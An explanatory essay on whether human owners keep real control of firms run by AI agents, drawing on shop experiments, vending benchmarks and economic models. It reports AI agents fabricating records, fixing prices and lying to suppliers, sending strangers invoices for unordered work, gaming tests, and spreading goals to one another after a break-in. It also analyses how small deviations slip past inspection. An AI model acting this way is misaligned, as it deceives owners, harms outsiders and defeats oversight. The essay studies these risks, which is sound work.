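A trial could test this by having the same AI system manage a hundred similar businesses for a year. The owners of fifty would review its decisions every week, and the other owners would not review them. At the end, all the owners would judge a random sample of decisions and ask for half of their business's cash. Christiano's view would gain support if the unsupervised businesses handed over the cash and their owners approved of the sampled decisions. Critch's view would gain support if the unsupervised businesses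 had grown faster by making choices their owners regretted, and those owners still skipped the reviews the next year because their competitors were skipping them.

The size of the difference in growth also matters. If weekly reviews slowed a business's growth by 0.1%, most boards would keep them, and the earlier example of companies growing at 50% and 60% would be much too pessimistic.

Shulman's argument needs different evidence, such as whether governments that compete for industry have kept to a common rule when one of them could get rich by breaking it. Evidence of how they behaved before a disaster would be especially useful, since the production web looks beneficial until late in the story.

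Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) offers some evidence on whether businesses already leave AI to work alone, using figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate card spending. If AI worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of a week's use. Among Ramp's business customers, Sunday accounted for 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. Ramp's economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work. The data are better evidence that employees start the work than that they supervise it, because an employee can start a job on a weekday and never read the result.

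### What happened when AI agents ran businesses

Nobody has run the hundred-business trial, but since 2025 several companies have put AI agents in charge of small businesses. In one of the first experiments, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message.

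Anthropic reported that Claude lost money running the shop. It passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. When an employee questioned giving staff a 25% discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claude agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

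Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools, and another AI agent as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but the chief executive probably contributed little to this. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights, the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Requiring the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before making an offer helped more.

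This matters to an owner who plans to have one AI supervise another, but the people in charge never lost control of the shop. When a staff member convinced the AI shopkeeper that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, the people in charge stepped in and restored the AI they had chosen as chief executive. The shopkeeper could also pay suppliers only through a human.

**Simulated businesses** have made much more money. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and deal with late deliveries and refund demands. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. A strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

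The agents also cheat. In another version of the test, several agents run competing machines in the same place and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol then cut its price to $2.14.

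Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The model also falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the rival's prices.

The instructions in *Vending-Bench 2* tell the model that only its bank balance counts, so the agents that fixed prices were at least partly doing as they were told. But price fixing is a crime in the United States, and a real owner would probably prefer a smaller balance to a prosecution. As with the chemical company, the agent pursues the number in its instructions at the expense of other things its owner cares about. The cartels also fit Critch's expectation that firms will find it easier to bargain over simple goals, although Sol's one-cent betrayal suggests that even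 those bargains may not last.

**Real shops** have done worse. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna, which runs on Claude models. It gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported after four months that the store was down $62,000. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported after five months that just over $60,000 was left. These figures conflict unless somebody added money, but the store was losing money either way. According to etailment, sales came to about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs owed Anthropic for using the AI.

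Luna was too lenient with its staff. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the store. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. According to the Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Andon Labs then told Luna to look up its policies and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs also had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law, according to etailment.

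The company's café in Stockholm shows how long a bad decision can last. In the summer, its AI manager, Mona, noticed that staff were throwing away unsold pastries and stopped ordering fresh food, which cut the waste. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) found in November that the only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, saw the empty display and left. Andon Labs had meanwhile moved Mona to a newer model.

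The worst treatment of outsiders came in an experiment by the company Bottleneck Labs, which gave seven AI agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the agents earned nothing from customers and sent 2,797 emails. When email services limited how much Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 could send, it sent 50 strangers invoices totaling $12,350 for work they had never ordered. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate way to sell. Grok 4.5 collected addresses from a forum where people were looking for work and advertised a résumé service to them. One recipient reported getting about three emails a day. The experimenters stopped the Qwen run and cancelled the invoices after recipients complained about the spam.

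In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each invented and ran five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business started with $1,000, a bank account and a website. The agents could not contact strangers to make sales, and had to deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models.

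| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It bought an average of $65 of advertising for each business, refused to agree to websites' terms of service for any of them, and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini did more by itself, but twice entered a made-up date of birth on a form, which Fable refused to do. An owner who cared only about profit would hire Astra, but one who wanted a business that might grow would probably choose Fable.

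These experiments are better evidence of how competent the agents are than of how loyal they are. No agent refused to stop or tried to keep the money, but the sums were tiny and the owners were researchers who had set out to watch. Even so, bad decisions sometimes went on for months, and the people behind the Qwen agent learned from strangers what it was doing.

The results also don't show that owners must give up control to compete, since none of the real businesses was profitable enough to put pressure on competitors. The closest thing to evidence for Critch's view is a remark by Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson, reported by etailment, that more ruthless models had made more profit in tests. If that held for real businesses, owners who wanted a considerate manager would have to accept lower profits, while some of their competitors would choose a more ruthless one.

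### Signs that control is only nominal

Shareholders can keep all their legal rights and still be unable to use them, so it makes sense to look at what happens when they try.

A board might find that it can't reverse its company's decisions. Bottleneck Labs could cancel invoices with little trouble, but closing a firm that supplies most of a city's food would require another way to feed the city. Some decisions, such as building a dam, are hard to reverse for ordinary reasons. It is more worrying if the board can't change who makes the decisions. A board could test this each year by putting somebody else in charge of one division for a month and recording the cost. If the cost kept rising, or if only the AI the board wanted to replace could do the job, the board would have little practical power to dismiss it.

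Owners also need a way to check what the company tells them. During the first phase of Project Vend, Claude's notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Staff could tell this was false because they worked in the same building. The shareholders of a large automated company would need information that didn't come from its software, such as bank records, customers' complaints or a visit to the warehouse. An auditor that ran on the same model as the management might miss the same things. If the company moved its business into a currency that no bank could trace, as in Critch's story, the owners would lose one of their best records.

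The most direct test is for owners to ask the company for money. A company that pays no dividend may still be serving its owners' interests, because reinvestment can make them richer later. But a high share price doesn't prove that the company would ever pay them, since a shareholder who sells is paid by the buyer. The owners of a company worth $10 billion could instead press for a dividend of $500 million. In the United States the board decides on dividends, so they might have to replace the board first. If the company always had a reason to wait another year, or paid in a currency that only other automated firms accepted, the owners couldn't use the dividend to buy food or pay rent, whatever their shares were worth.

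## Testing whether competition between machine-run producers protects people

Competition might protect owners who cannot direct their firms. If a bakery's manager spends money meant for flour on statues, its bread will cost more than a competitor's and customers will leave. Software that runs a firm would face the same pressure, but unlike a human manager, it can install copies of itself in the firm's new equipment. Three recent models address whether markets still favour producers that serve people when machines decide how to use output or computing time.

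### Software that builds its own successors

In Ely and Szentes's model, people own the firms and a fixed supply of electricity. Each firm has one machine, which turns electricity into consumption goods and new machines. The firm decides how much electricity to supply, but the machine's software decides how to split the output. The software puts the first h units into new machines and the rest into consumption goods, and it installs a copy of itself on every new machine.

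A machine lasts for one period, so the best software has h = 1, which means its machine makes one replacement and leaves the rest of its output for people. If the machine makes 3 units in all, people get 2. Suppose a copying error produces software with h = 1.2. With the same electricity, its machine makes 1.2 copies of itself and leaves people 1.8 units. After ten generations, this software would be on about six times as many machines, even though nobody designed it to spread.

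Prices can prevent this if buyers understand the software perfectly. Each kind of machine then has its own price, and the price of machines with h above 1 can be zero. A firm that owns one would have to pay for electricity to make copies it couldn't sell, so it stops the machine before it makes more than one copy. Ely and Szentes prove that every competitive equilibrium is efficient in this case. If all machines sold for the same price, the economy would start out just as efficient, but the self-promoting software could spread.

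If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, every machine has the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. Software with h above 1 then outgrows the rest. In the one stable equilibrium, machines make only machines and people consume nothing. A machine that began making food again would leave fewer copies than the others, and its line would die out.

### Why nearly perfect inspection may not be enough

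Between these extremes, a buyer sees an imperfect reading of how many machines the seller's machine produced. The reading equals the true number plus a random error of at most a in either direction. Efficient machines make one copy each, so any reading up to 1 + a looks normal. Buyers expect only efficient machines and pay full price for anything that looks normal. The harshest thing they can do with other machines is scrap them. Software of type h therefore multiplies in each generation by at least

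h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. The first factor is the software's reproductive advantage, and the second is the chance that its reading looks normal.

In an invented example, readings are always within 0.1 of the truth, and the errors follow a triangular distribution in which small errors are more likely than large ones. Buyers scrap every machine with an abnormal reading.

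| Machines made in excess of one | Chance of an abnormal reading | Change in numbers per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |
| 10% | 50% | −45% |

Buyers can easily stop a machine that makes 10% too many copies of itself, but not one that makes 1% too many. This is because halving the excess halves the machine's reproductive advantage but cuts the chance of an abnormal reading to a quarter. If the excess is small enough, the advantage always outweighs the risk of detection, and better instruments only reduce how large that excess can be. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless inspection is perfect, the only stable equilibrium is one in which people consume nothing.

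The proof assumes that measurement errors become gradually rarer as they approach the largest possible error. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1% too many copies would give an abnormal reading 5% of the time, and the number of such machines would fall by 4% per generation. Most measurement errors do become rarer in this way, so the assumption is reasonable, but the result doesn't hold for every imperfect instrument.

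The theorem also compares resting points without considering how long it takes to move between them. In the example, software that starts on one machine in a million and grows by 0.5% per generation would need about 2,800 generations to catch up with the efficient kind. If readings were ten times as accurate, the fastest-spreading deviation would need about 276,000 generations. Even the shorter time would be 28,000 years for factory robots that last ten years, though it would be only four months for software agents that copied themselves every hour.

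### If owners can retrain or unplug the machines

Making copying errors rarer doesn't help much in this model, because a single error can spread. It could even make buyers more careless. A buyer who had seen many self-promoting machines would be suspicious of a reading of 1.09, while buyers who have never seen one pay full price.

Correcting the machines' software would help a great deal. Ely and Szentes assume that people cannot modify it, so every error passes to the next generation. If owners could instead reinstall a clean copy on randomly chosen machines, doing so for 0.5% of machines in each generation would cancel the growth of the most successful deviation in the example, even if the owners never knew which machines had it. If buyers had no readings and the faulty software had h = 1.2, owners would have to reinstall the clean copy on at least a sixth of the machines in each generation.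 In both cases, they would need a clean copy and a way to install it that the machines didn't control.

Buyers could also pool their readings. Software that makes 1% too many machines has to become common before it does much harm, and by then buyers would have many readings to pool. The average of 10,000 readings in the example would typically be within 0.0004 of the truth, so an excess of 0.01 would stand out. Buyers would need to know which machines run the same software, but they could find out by comparing the code, even if nobody understood it. Software that changed slightly with each copy would be harder to track. Hadfield and Koh also warn that if AI agents do the shopping, the price distortions they cause might get worse when AI also runs production.

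The prediction of zero consumption also assumes that electricity has no use outside the factories. When machines make only machines, firms pay nothing for electricity, and its owners supply it anyway because they have no other use for it. If they could heat their homes with it, it would keep a positive price, and firms that made only machines would lose money and close. Efficient production would still be unstable, but people would have heating.

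How much control owners keep over copying is part of a wider dispute about whether AI will evolve. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who think that AI systems capable of evolving could bring about a major transition in evolution. There have been only seven or eight such transitions in nearly 4 billion years. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, point out that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and are not convinced that selection must give AI animals' drives for survival and dominance. Farmers who choose which cows to breed get more milk, even though their cows mutate as much as wild cattle do. Still, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) says that evolution without human supervision could be a grave danger. Ely and Szentes's machines evolve without that supervision, because people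 can cut off their electricity but have no control over which software the machines copy.

### What selection did to a population of language models

Selection can change AI agents quickly even if none of them is trying to spread. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes markets in which twenty agents did arithmetic with five-digit numbers. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. An agent earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

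In one market, each wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

No agent knew the payment rules or received any feedback. At first, the average agent in the second market wrote 309 tokens to earn 100 units, so it would have used up its starting balance of 1,000 by the fifth round. Agents whose instructions discouraged writing lasted longer, but they usually got the sum wrong because they didn't write out their working. One surviving set of instructions began "You are a silent calculator". When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random instead, accuracy ended at 67%, so the rewording by itself didn't cause the collapse.

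The results from the two markets fit both halves of Ely and Szentes's argument. Competition improved performance where the market penalised failure and worsened it where the market didn't. But the second market had no real customers, and they would presumably stop paying for sums that were wrong nine times out of ten. The experiment is a better guide to services that buyers can't check, such as a diagnosis that a patient must take on trust.

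### Producers that refuse to trade with selfish partners

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asked whether machines could keep one another serving people after people had lost all control of production. In the model, AI agents run farms that grow either barley or hops. Beer requires both, so each barley farm meets a random hops farm and the two agents decide whether to trade. If both agree, each farm gets beer, sends some of it to people and invests the rest in expansion. Farms that invest more take over more of the farms that fail and run them by their own rules.

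People write the original rules but have no power after that. The agents can read each other's rules before they trade, which gives them a way to punish selfishness. For a farm with rules x that sends a share s of its beer to people, expected investment is

f(x) = (1 − s) × Σ μ(x′) τ(x, x′)

Here μ(x′) is the proportion of farms with rules x′, and τ(x, x′) is 1 if the two would trade and 0 if either would refuse. The sum is therefore the chance that the farm makes any beer. Rules whose f is above the average become more common.

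Generosity alone fails immediately because, if every farm sends half its beer to people, a newcomer that makes just as much and keeps all of it expands twice as fast.

If farms refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't share, a farm that shares but trades with everybody does just as well, because nobody checks whether it punishes others. Once enough farms have stopped punishing, selfish ones can move in. Adding a rule against trading with farms that don't punish creates the same problem, since nobody checks whether farms follow that rule either. Chassang proves that any finite series of such rules can break down, starting with the last one.

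Farms that share with people can outcompete selfish ones if they follow a rule that refers to itself. Each farm shares, and refuses to trade with any farm that doesn't follow all the same rules, including this one. Suppose these "norm enforcers" run 90% of farms and send half their beer to people, while the other 10% are selfish. An enforcer can trade 90% of the time and invests half of what it makes, so its investment averages 0.45. A selfish farm invests everything it makes but can trade only with other selfish farms, so its investment averages 0.10 and it grows more slowly.

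This works only while selfish farms are few. If 40% of farms are selfish, they invest 0.40 on average and the enforcers only 0.30. The tipping point is one third, so random changes to the rules have to turn only a third of farms selfish to destroy the norm, but would have to convert two thirds of selfish farms to restore it. If such changes are very rare and equally likely in either direction, a group of 11 farms would follow the norm about 0.1% of the time, and larger groups even less.

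Chassang's remedy is for the farms to suspend their principles while they are losing. "Pragmatic" enforcers trade with everyone and send people nothing while they are a minority. Once they are a majority, they begin refusing to trade with outsiders, but they start sharing only when they run enough farms to do so without falling behind. To share half their beer, for example, they must first run two thirds of the farms. With this strategy, they never grow more slowly than selfish farms, and in the long run they control every farm at least half the time. People would get nothing from them in the bad periods and would need another way to stay alive.

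### How long the farms kept sharing

Chassang also tested the rules with AI agents, using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna to make the decisions on 100 farms for 100 rounds. Each farm had up to ten written principles, which were also its only memory. After every round, 40 farms changed hands, each farm had a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten from scratch, and all the agents revised their principles based on what had happened. Every set of starting rules told farms to send people at least half their beer, except that pragmatic farms could send 30% if their partner made no commitment to share. The figures are averages over ten runs.

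| Starting rules | Share of beer sent to people | Total sent to people | Total beer made | Trades that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, trade with anyone | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Share, refuse selfish partners | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Share, refuse anyone without the full norm | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version of the norm | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Punishment under the full norm raised people's share from 22% to 27% but gave them hardly any more beer, because so many farms refused to trade with each other. Pragmatic farms refused about as many trades but still sent people 25% more beer.

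Sharing declined over time under all four sets of rules, and under the first three it fell to about 6% by the last twenty rounds. Most agents changed gradually, by adding notes about which seeds grew best, merging the promise to people with goals about growth, or making the promise conditional. Agents kept refusing trades after they had mostly stopped sharing, even though the refusals were supposed to protect sharing. That combination is probably the worst one for people. Runs with the open model Qwen3-8B also drifted, and the four sets of rules ranked in the same order.

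Punishing cheats has worked better among humans because it often makes the group that does it more successful. Chassang's farms gain nothing as a group from sending beer to people, so the norm of sending it is a burden even if every farm follows it.

The farms can enforce a norm only because they can read each other's rules. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) suggests how powerful that can be. In its simulations, programs that could read one another's code went through repeated rounds of selection, and every population ended up cooperating. Programs that cooperated unconditionally were still open to exploitation. The most robust program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. But these programs gained from cooperating with each other, and people outside the market have nothing to offer Chassang's farms. And when a company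 publishes rules for its AI, there may be no way to confirm that the AI consults them in each decision.

The farms also need each other. If one farm could grow both barley and hops, it could make beer without a partner, and the others couldn't hurt it by refusing to work with it. Chassang accepts that the scheme fails if production becomes concentrated and integrated, though a few companies could supply most of the underlying AI models as long as the agents using them stayed separate.

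### When a firm's AI works for the wrong score

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) studied a more familiar economy, in which people own the firms and receive all the wages and profits. Each firm has an amount A of AI capacity. An AI agent uses part of it, a, for the firm's real work and diverts the rest, b, to raising a score that the owner doesn't value. For example, a coding agent might spend its computing time getting programs to pass tests without making them work. The owner knows the agent's objective but can't dictate how it uses the capacity.

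The agent chooses b to maximize

m(X) × Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

The first term is the profit Π from useful work, multiplied by m(X), the fraction of profit that firms expect to keep after a possible disaster. X is the total amount of capacity that agents divert across the economy. The second term is the score, where ψ is the importance the agent gives it and b₀ sets how quickly further diversion stops paying off. The agent diverts capacity until

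m(X) × Π′(a) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

which means that one more diverted unit would cost as much in expected profit as it would add in score.

Markets restrain the agents through what Pinter calls price discipline. If agents across the economy divert more capacity, their firms have less useful AI for engineers to work with, so the firms hire fewer engineers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, and because the agents care partly about profit, they return some capacity to useful work. Workers bear part of the cost of this discipline through lower pay.

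Automation has two opposing effects on this price discipline. The discipline should weaken as people leave production, because a loss of useful AI capacity then raises the value of another unit by less. In a version of the model with constant returns to scale, halving useful capacity raises that value by 57% if workers receive 65% of income, but by only 7% if they receive 10%. Automation also makes useful AI work worth more by letting AI do more tasks, which discourages diversion. In Pinter's example, a fall in labour's share from 65% to 55% cuts diversion from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%, even though wages fall by 11%.

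### How a shared risk can defeat the market

The discipline can break down if diversion endangers everyone. Pinter assumes that the probability of a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. A disaster would reduce profits but leave the agents' scores untouched. If agents expect a lot of diversion elsewhere, they expect their firms to lose much of their profit, so useful work seems less worthwhile and they divert more themselves.

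The same economy can then settle at two levels of diversion. In one of Pinter's examples, agents divert either about 3% or about 87% of capacity. A third equilibrium, at 35%, is unstable, so a small change in what agents expect would push the economy towards one of the other two. A disaster destroys 99% of output. Its probability is about 14% at the low level of diversion and almost 99% at the high level, where output before any disaster is also about a third lower. The agents want the same things in both cases and differ only in what they expect of each other.

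No single owner can move the economy from the bad outcome to the good one, because each firm is too small to change the overall risk. Competition can also lead owners to install too much AI. In another example, each firm installs 1 unit of capacity, while people would be best off with about 0.86. When every firm expands, wages rise, which makes useful work less attractive to the agents. An owner deciding whether to expand doesn't count this effect or the added danger to other firms. With two industries, though, extra AI capacity in one can make the other's products scarcer and draw the other's agents back to useful work, so installing more can be better for people.

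More verification may not make people better off by itself. If all firms introduce hidden tests that make the score harder to inflate, their agents do more useful work, the firms compete for engineers, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so the agents shift some capacity back to inflating the score. Diversion still falls, but by less than each owner expected when deciding what to spend on tests.

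Pinter finds that firms already spend slightly too much on verification if there is no shared risk. If there is a shared risk, verification also makes a disaster less likely, which may or may not be worth the extra cost. The benefit is clearer if firms pay for verification by buying a little less AI capacity.

To gauge the likely numbers, Pinter asked four language models to assess an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their twelve central assessments implied that agents would divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of disaster and no second equilibrium. Two of the 36 scenarios they proposed implied chances of disaster of about 68% and 83%. These are guesses by AI models about AI models, and the low diversion in the central assessments largely reflects what the models were asked to supply.

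### Which results would carry over to a real economy

| | Ely and Szentes | Chassang | Pinter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the producers | People | AI agents | People |
| What competition changes | Which software is common | Which rules are common | How much capacity agents divert |
| What protects people | Low prices for self-promoting machines | Refusal to trade with selfish farms | Useful work pays more when it is scarce |
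| What can defeat it | Deviations too small to detect | Repeated weakening of the rules | A shared risk to profits |

As in Critch's production web, the people in Ely and Szentes's model own every firm and can still end up with nothing, even though no patient saver's wealth gradually outgrows theirs.

Pinter's model requires the smallest change from the present, because firms only have to give work to AI agents that care about something besides profit, and no software has to copy itself. Price discipline should operate to some extent wherever useful work becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. The second equilibrium is more speculative because it depends on how much danger diverted capacity creates and whether agents take that danger into account.

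Ely and Szentes's result is relevant when AI systems choose, build or train their own successors. Their warning about small, unnoticed deviations would apply even if people could prevent consumption from falling to zero. Such deviations might also spread without machines copying themselves in full. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. Chassang notes that the agents don't seem to have fully copied themselves, but that they spread methods and goals to one another through a message board. An owner who checked only the software on each computer could miss a change that spread this way.

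Mutual discipline through trade looks more like a temporary safeguard than a permanent one, because sharing declined in every simulation. It also depends on having many producers that need one another, which isn't always an advantage in Pinter's model. In that model, an AI provider that controls many firms has a reason to divert less, because a disaster would hit all its clients at once. But diversion also holds down its clients' wage bills, which gives it a reason to divert more. Breaking up such a provider could therefore increase or reduce diversion, whereas merging Chassang's barley and hops farms would remove the only check they have on each other.

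## Judging when war and seizure pay

Competition protects people from a producer only if treating them badly costs the producer money. A bakery loses business if it poisons its customers, but a company that makes artillery shells loses none when the shells land on people who were never its customers. If the company refuses an order, a competitor can take it.

### Who chooses, who pays and who suffers

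Suppose a minister orders $100 million of shells, which cost $80 million to make. The army fires them at a town across the border and destroys homes worth $300 million. The manufacturer accurately reports a profit of $20 million, because no accounting rule requires it to record the destroyed homes.

When a parent buys a car, the same person chooses, pays for and drives it, so the sale is fairly good evidence that the car is worth its price to the parent. With the shells, the minister chose, taxpayers paid and the townspeople suffered, so the profit is evidence only that the minister was willing to spend taxpayers' money. The first welfare theorem doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that every externality has a price and that people get goods by trading.

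Profit from war can also come from preventing harm. If the town had bought air defences that saved its homes, the manufacturer of those defences might also have earned $20 million, and the two income statements would look alike.

### When enterprise goes into taking

Baumol (1990) argued in *Entrepreneurship* that every society has enterprising people, and that societies differ mainly in how these people get rich. He defined entrepreneurs as people ingenious at adding to their own wealth, power and prestige. They can do this productively, for example by finding a new way to make steel. A lawsuit that wins a monopoly is unproductive, since it moves money from customers to the winner and uses up lawyers' time. A raid is destructive if it burns some of the goods the raiders wanted to take. Entrepreneurs choose among these activities according to what Baumol called the "rules of the game", meaning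 the rewards a society attaches to each.

Upper-class Romans looked down on trade but not on the profits of public office. Cicero, who was considered an honest governor, legitimately earned 2.2 million sesterces from about a year in the province of Cilicia. He once said that 600,000 a year would pay for a life of luxury. Medieval barons were inventive in fighting each other for land and castles. They adopted the stirrup and the crossbow, and built round towers because attackers could bring down a square one by digging under its corners. In the fourteenth century, companies of mercenaries served whichever side offered the best terms, and between wars they planned campaigns of their own at the public's expense.

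Better rules seem to have changed what such people did. By the end of the eleventh century, European towns had won protection from arbitrary taxes and confiscation, and the church had restrained the barons' private wars. Water mills became common in France and southern England. But even mill owners sometimes preferred taking to producing. In the twelfth century, one got a court to ban nearby mills that ran on animal or human power.

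Baumol relied on historians' accounts and did not consider the evidence conclusive. Historians disagree, for example, about whether England's richest families in the late seventeenth century owed their wealth to the civil war or to royal favours. His theory is still useful here because it does not depend on why entrepreneurs want money. Someone who wants only to accumulate wealth would presumably sell medical care where courts are strong and run a militia where they are weak.

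### Choosing between producing and fighting

In *The Dark Side of the Force* (1994), the economist Jack Hirshleifer complained that his fellow economists study how people gain by trading with each other but neglect how they gain by exploiting each other. In his models, each side divides its resources between production and fighting, and the fighting determines who gets the output.

Suppose two sides have 100 units of resources each. Every unit they put into production yields one unit of output, and each side's share of the total output equals its share of the total fighting effort. If both only produced, they could have 100 each, but either could then take nearly everything with a tiny force, so both arm. They stop when each puts 50 into fighting. Output is then 100 and each side gets 50, half of what it could have had in peace.

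If one side has 200 units and the other has 100, both put 75 into fighting. They split the remaining output of 150 equally, so each ends up with 75 instead of the 200 or 100 it started with. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poor side gives up less by neglecting production, so it can match the rich side's army. The paradox disappears if a modest advantage in force wins almost everything, because the rich side can then build that advantage and keep the winnings.

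### A fight over a prize of 100

The cost of fighting is easier to see if the prize is fixed. Suppose two sides want a mineral deposit worth 100, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one side spends x and the other spends y, the first expects to gain

100 × x / (x + y) − x

If both spend 25, neither can do better by changing its spending. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected net gain is 50 − 25 = 25. A side that raised its spending to 35 would win 58% of the time but expect a net gain of 23, and one that cut its spending to 15 would expect 22.5.

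The two sides have spent 50, half the deposit's value, fighting over it. An arms seller with a 20% margin earns 10 of that 50, and the other 40 pays for materials, fuel and work. Suppose the fighting also does 30 of damage to nearby villagers.

| | Peaceful split | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Each side expects | 50 | 25 |
| Arms seller | 0 | 10 |
| Villagers | 0 | −30 |
| Total | 100 | 30 |

The seller gains 10 and everyone else loses 80. The two sides could pay the seller 11 to stay away and still be 39 better off together, but that wouldn't bring peace, because each would still have to trust the other. If one disarmed, the other could take the whole deposit at almost no cost. A court that could enforce an equal split would be worth up to 50 to them.

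The seller earns more if more sides join in. Four sides would spend 18.75 each, or 75 altogether, and the seller would earn 15. With ten sides, total spending would be 90. The seller also earns more when force is more decisive. If a side could triple its odds of winning by doubling its spending, instead of only doubling them, two sides would spend about 40 each.

### When the fighters are replaceable machines

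A leader who sends people to fight has to pay for their weapons and may be held responsible for their deaths. Suppose each unit of force requires weapons that cost 1 and leads to deaths that lose the leader support worth another 1. Each leader then gives up twice as much per unit of force as in the example above, so each side uses 12.5 units instead of 25. Weapons sales total 25, and the seller earns 5.

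Suppose machines replace the soldiers and provide the same force for the price of the weapons alone. Each side uses 25 units, sales double to 50, and the seller earns 10. The soldiers are far better off because they stay alive. The leaders gain nothing because each still gives up 25, now entirely in money. If damage to the villagers rises in proportion to the fighting, it doubles from 15 to 30.

Cheaper machines wouldn't reduce the bill either. If the price halved, each side would buy twice as many and spend the same 25.

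Machines could also make more prizes worth fighting over. Suppose a leader loses 30 from public anger by going to war, however small the war, and expects to gain only 25 from the fighting. The war isn't worth starting. If people care less about a war in which only machines are destroyed, and the loss from their anger falls to 5, the leader expects to come out 20 ahead. Leaders also have to allow for soldiers deserting or refusing to fire on a crowd, but machines might never refuse.

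But the machines still have owners, and an owner who had to pay to replace its wrecked robots would have good reason to avoid a war. A company that sells robots to both sides is in the best position, because its buyers pay for the losses.

### How investors reacted to peace, embargoes and coups

Whether a company gains from violence is hard to observe directly, so economists have looked at share prices. They estimate how a share usually moves with the rest of the market, and call any difference from that estimate an abnormal return. If a share would normally have risen by 1% one day but fell by 3%, its abnormal return was −4%. When the news that day was a surprise, the abnormal return shows roughly what investors thought the news was worth to the company.

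Angola's civil war ended suddenly after the rebel leader, Jonas Savimbi, died in an ambush on February 22, 2002. In *Diamonds Are Forever, Wars Are Not*, Guidolin and La Ferrara (2007) studied companies that held diamond concessions in Angola. These companies' abnormal return was about −4% on the day of Savimbi's death, even though their mines were in the middle of the fighting and peace would have been expected to help them. Similar companies without Angolan concessions showed no effect. Duarte, in a summary for Harvard, adds that the abnormal loss reached 7% over the next three days and was larger for companies with more of their assets in Angola.

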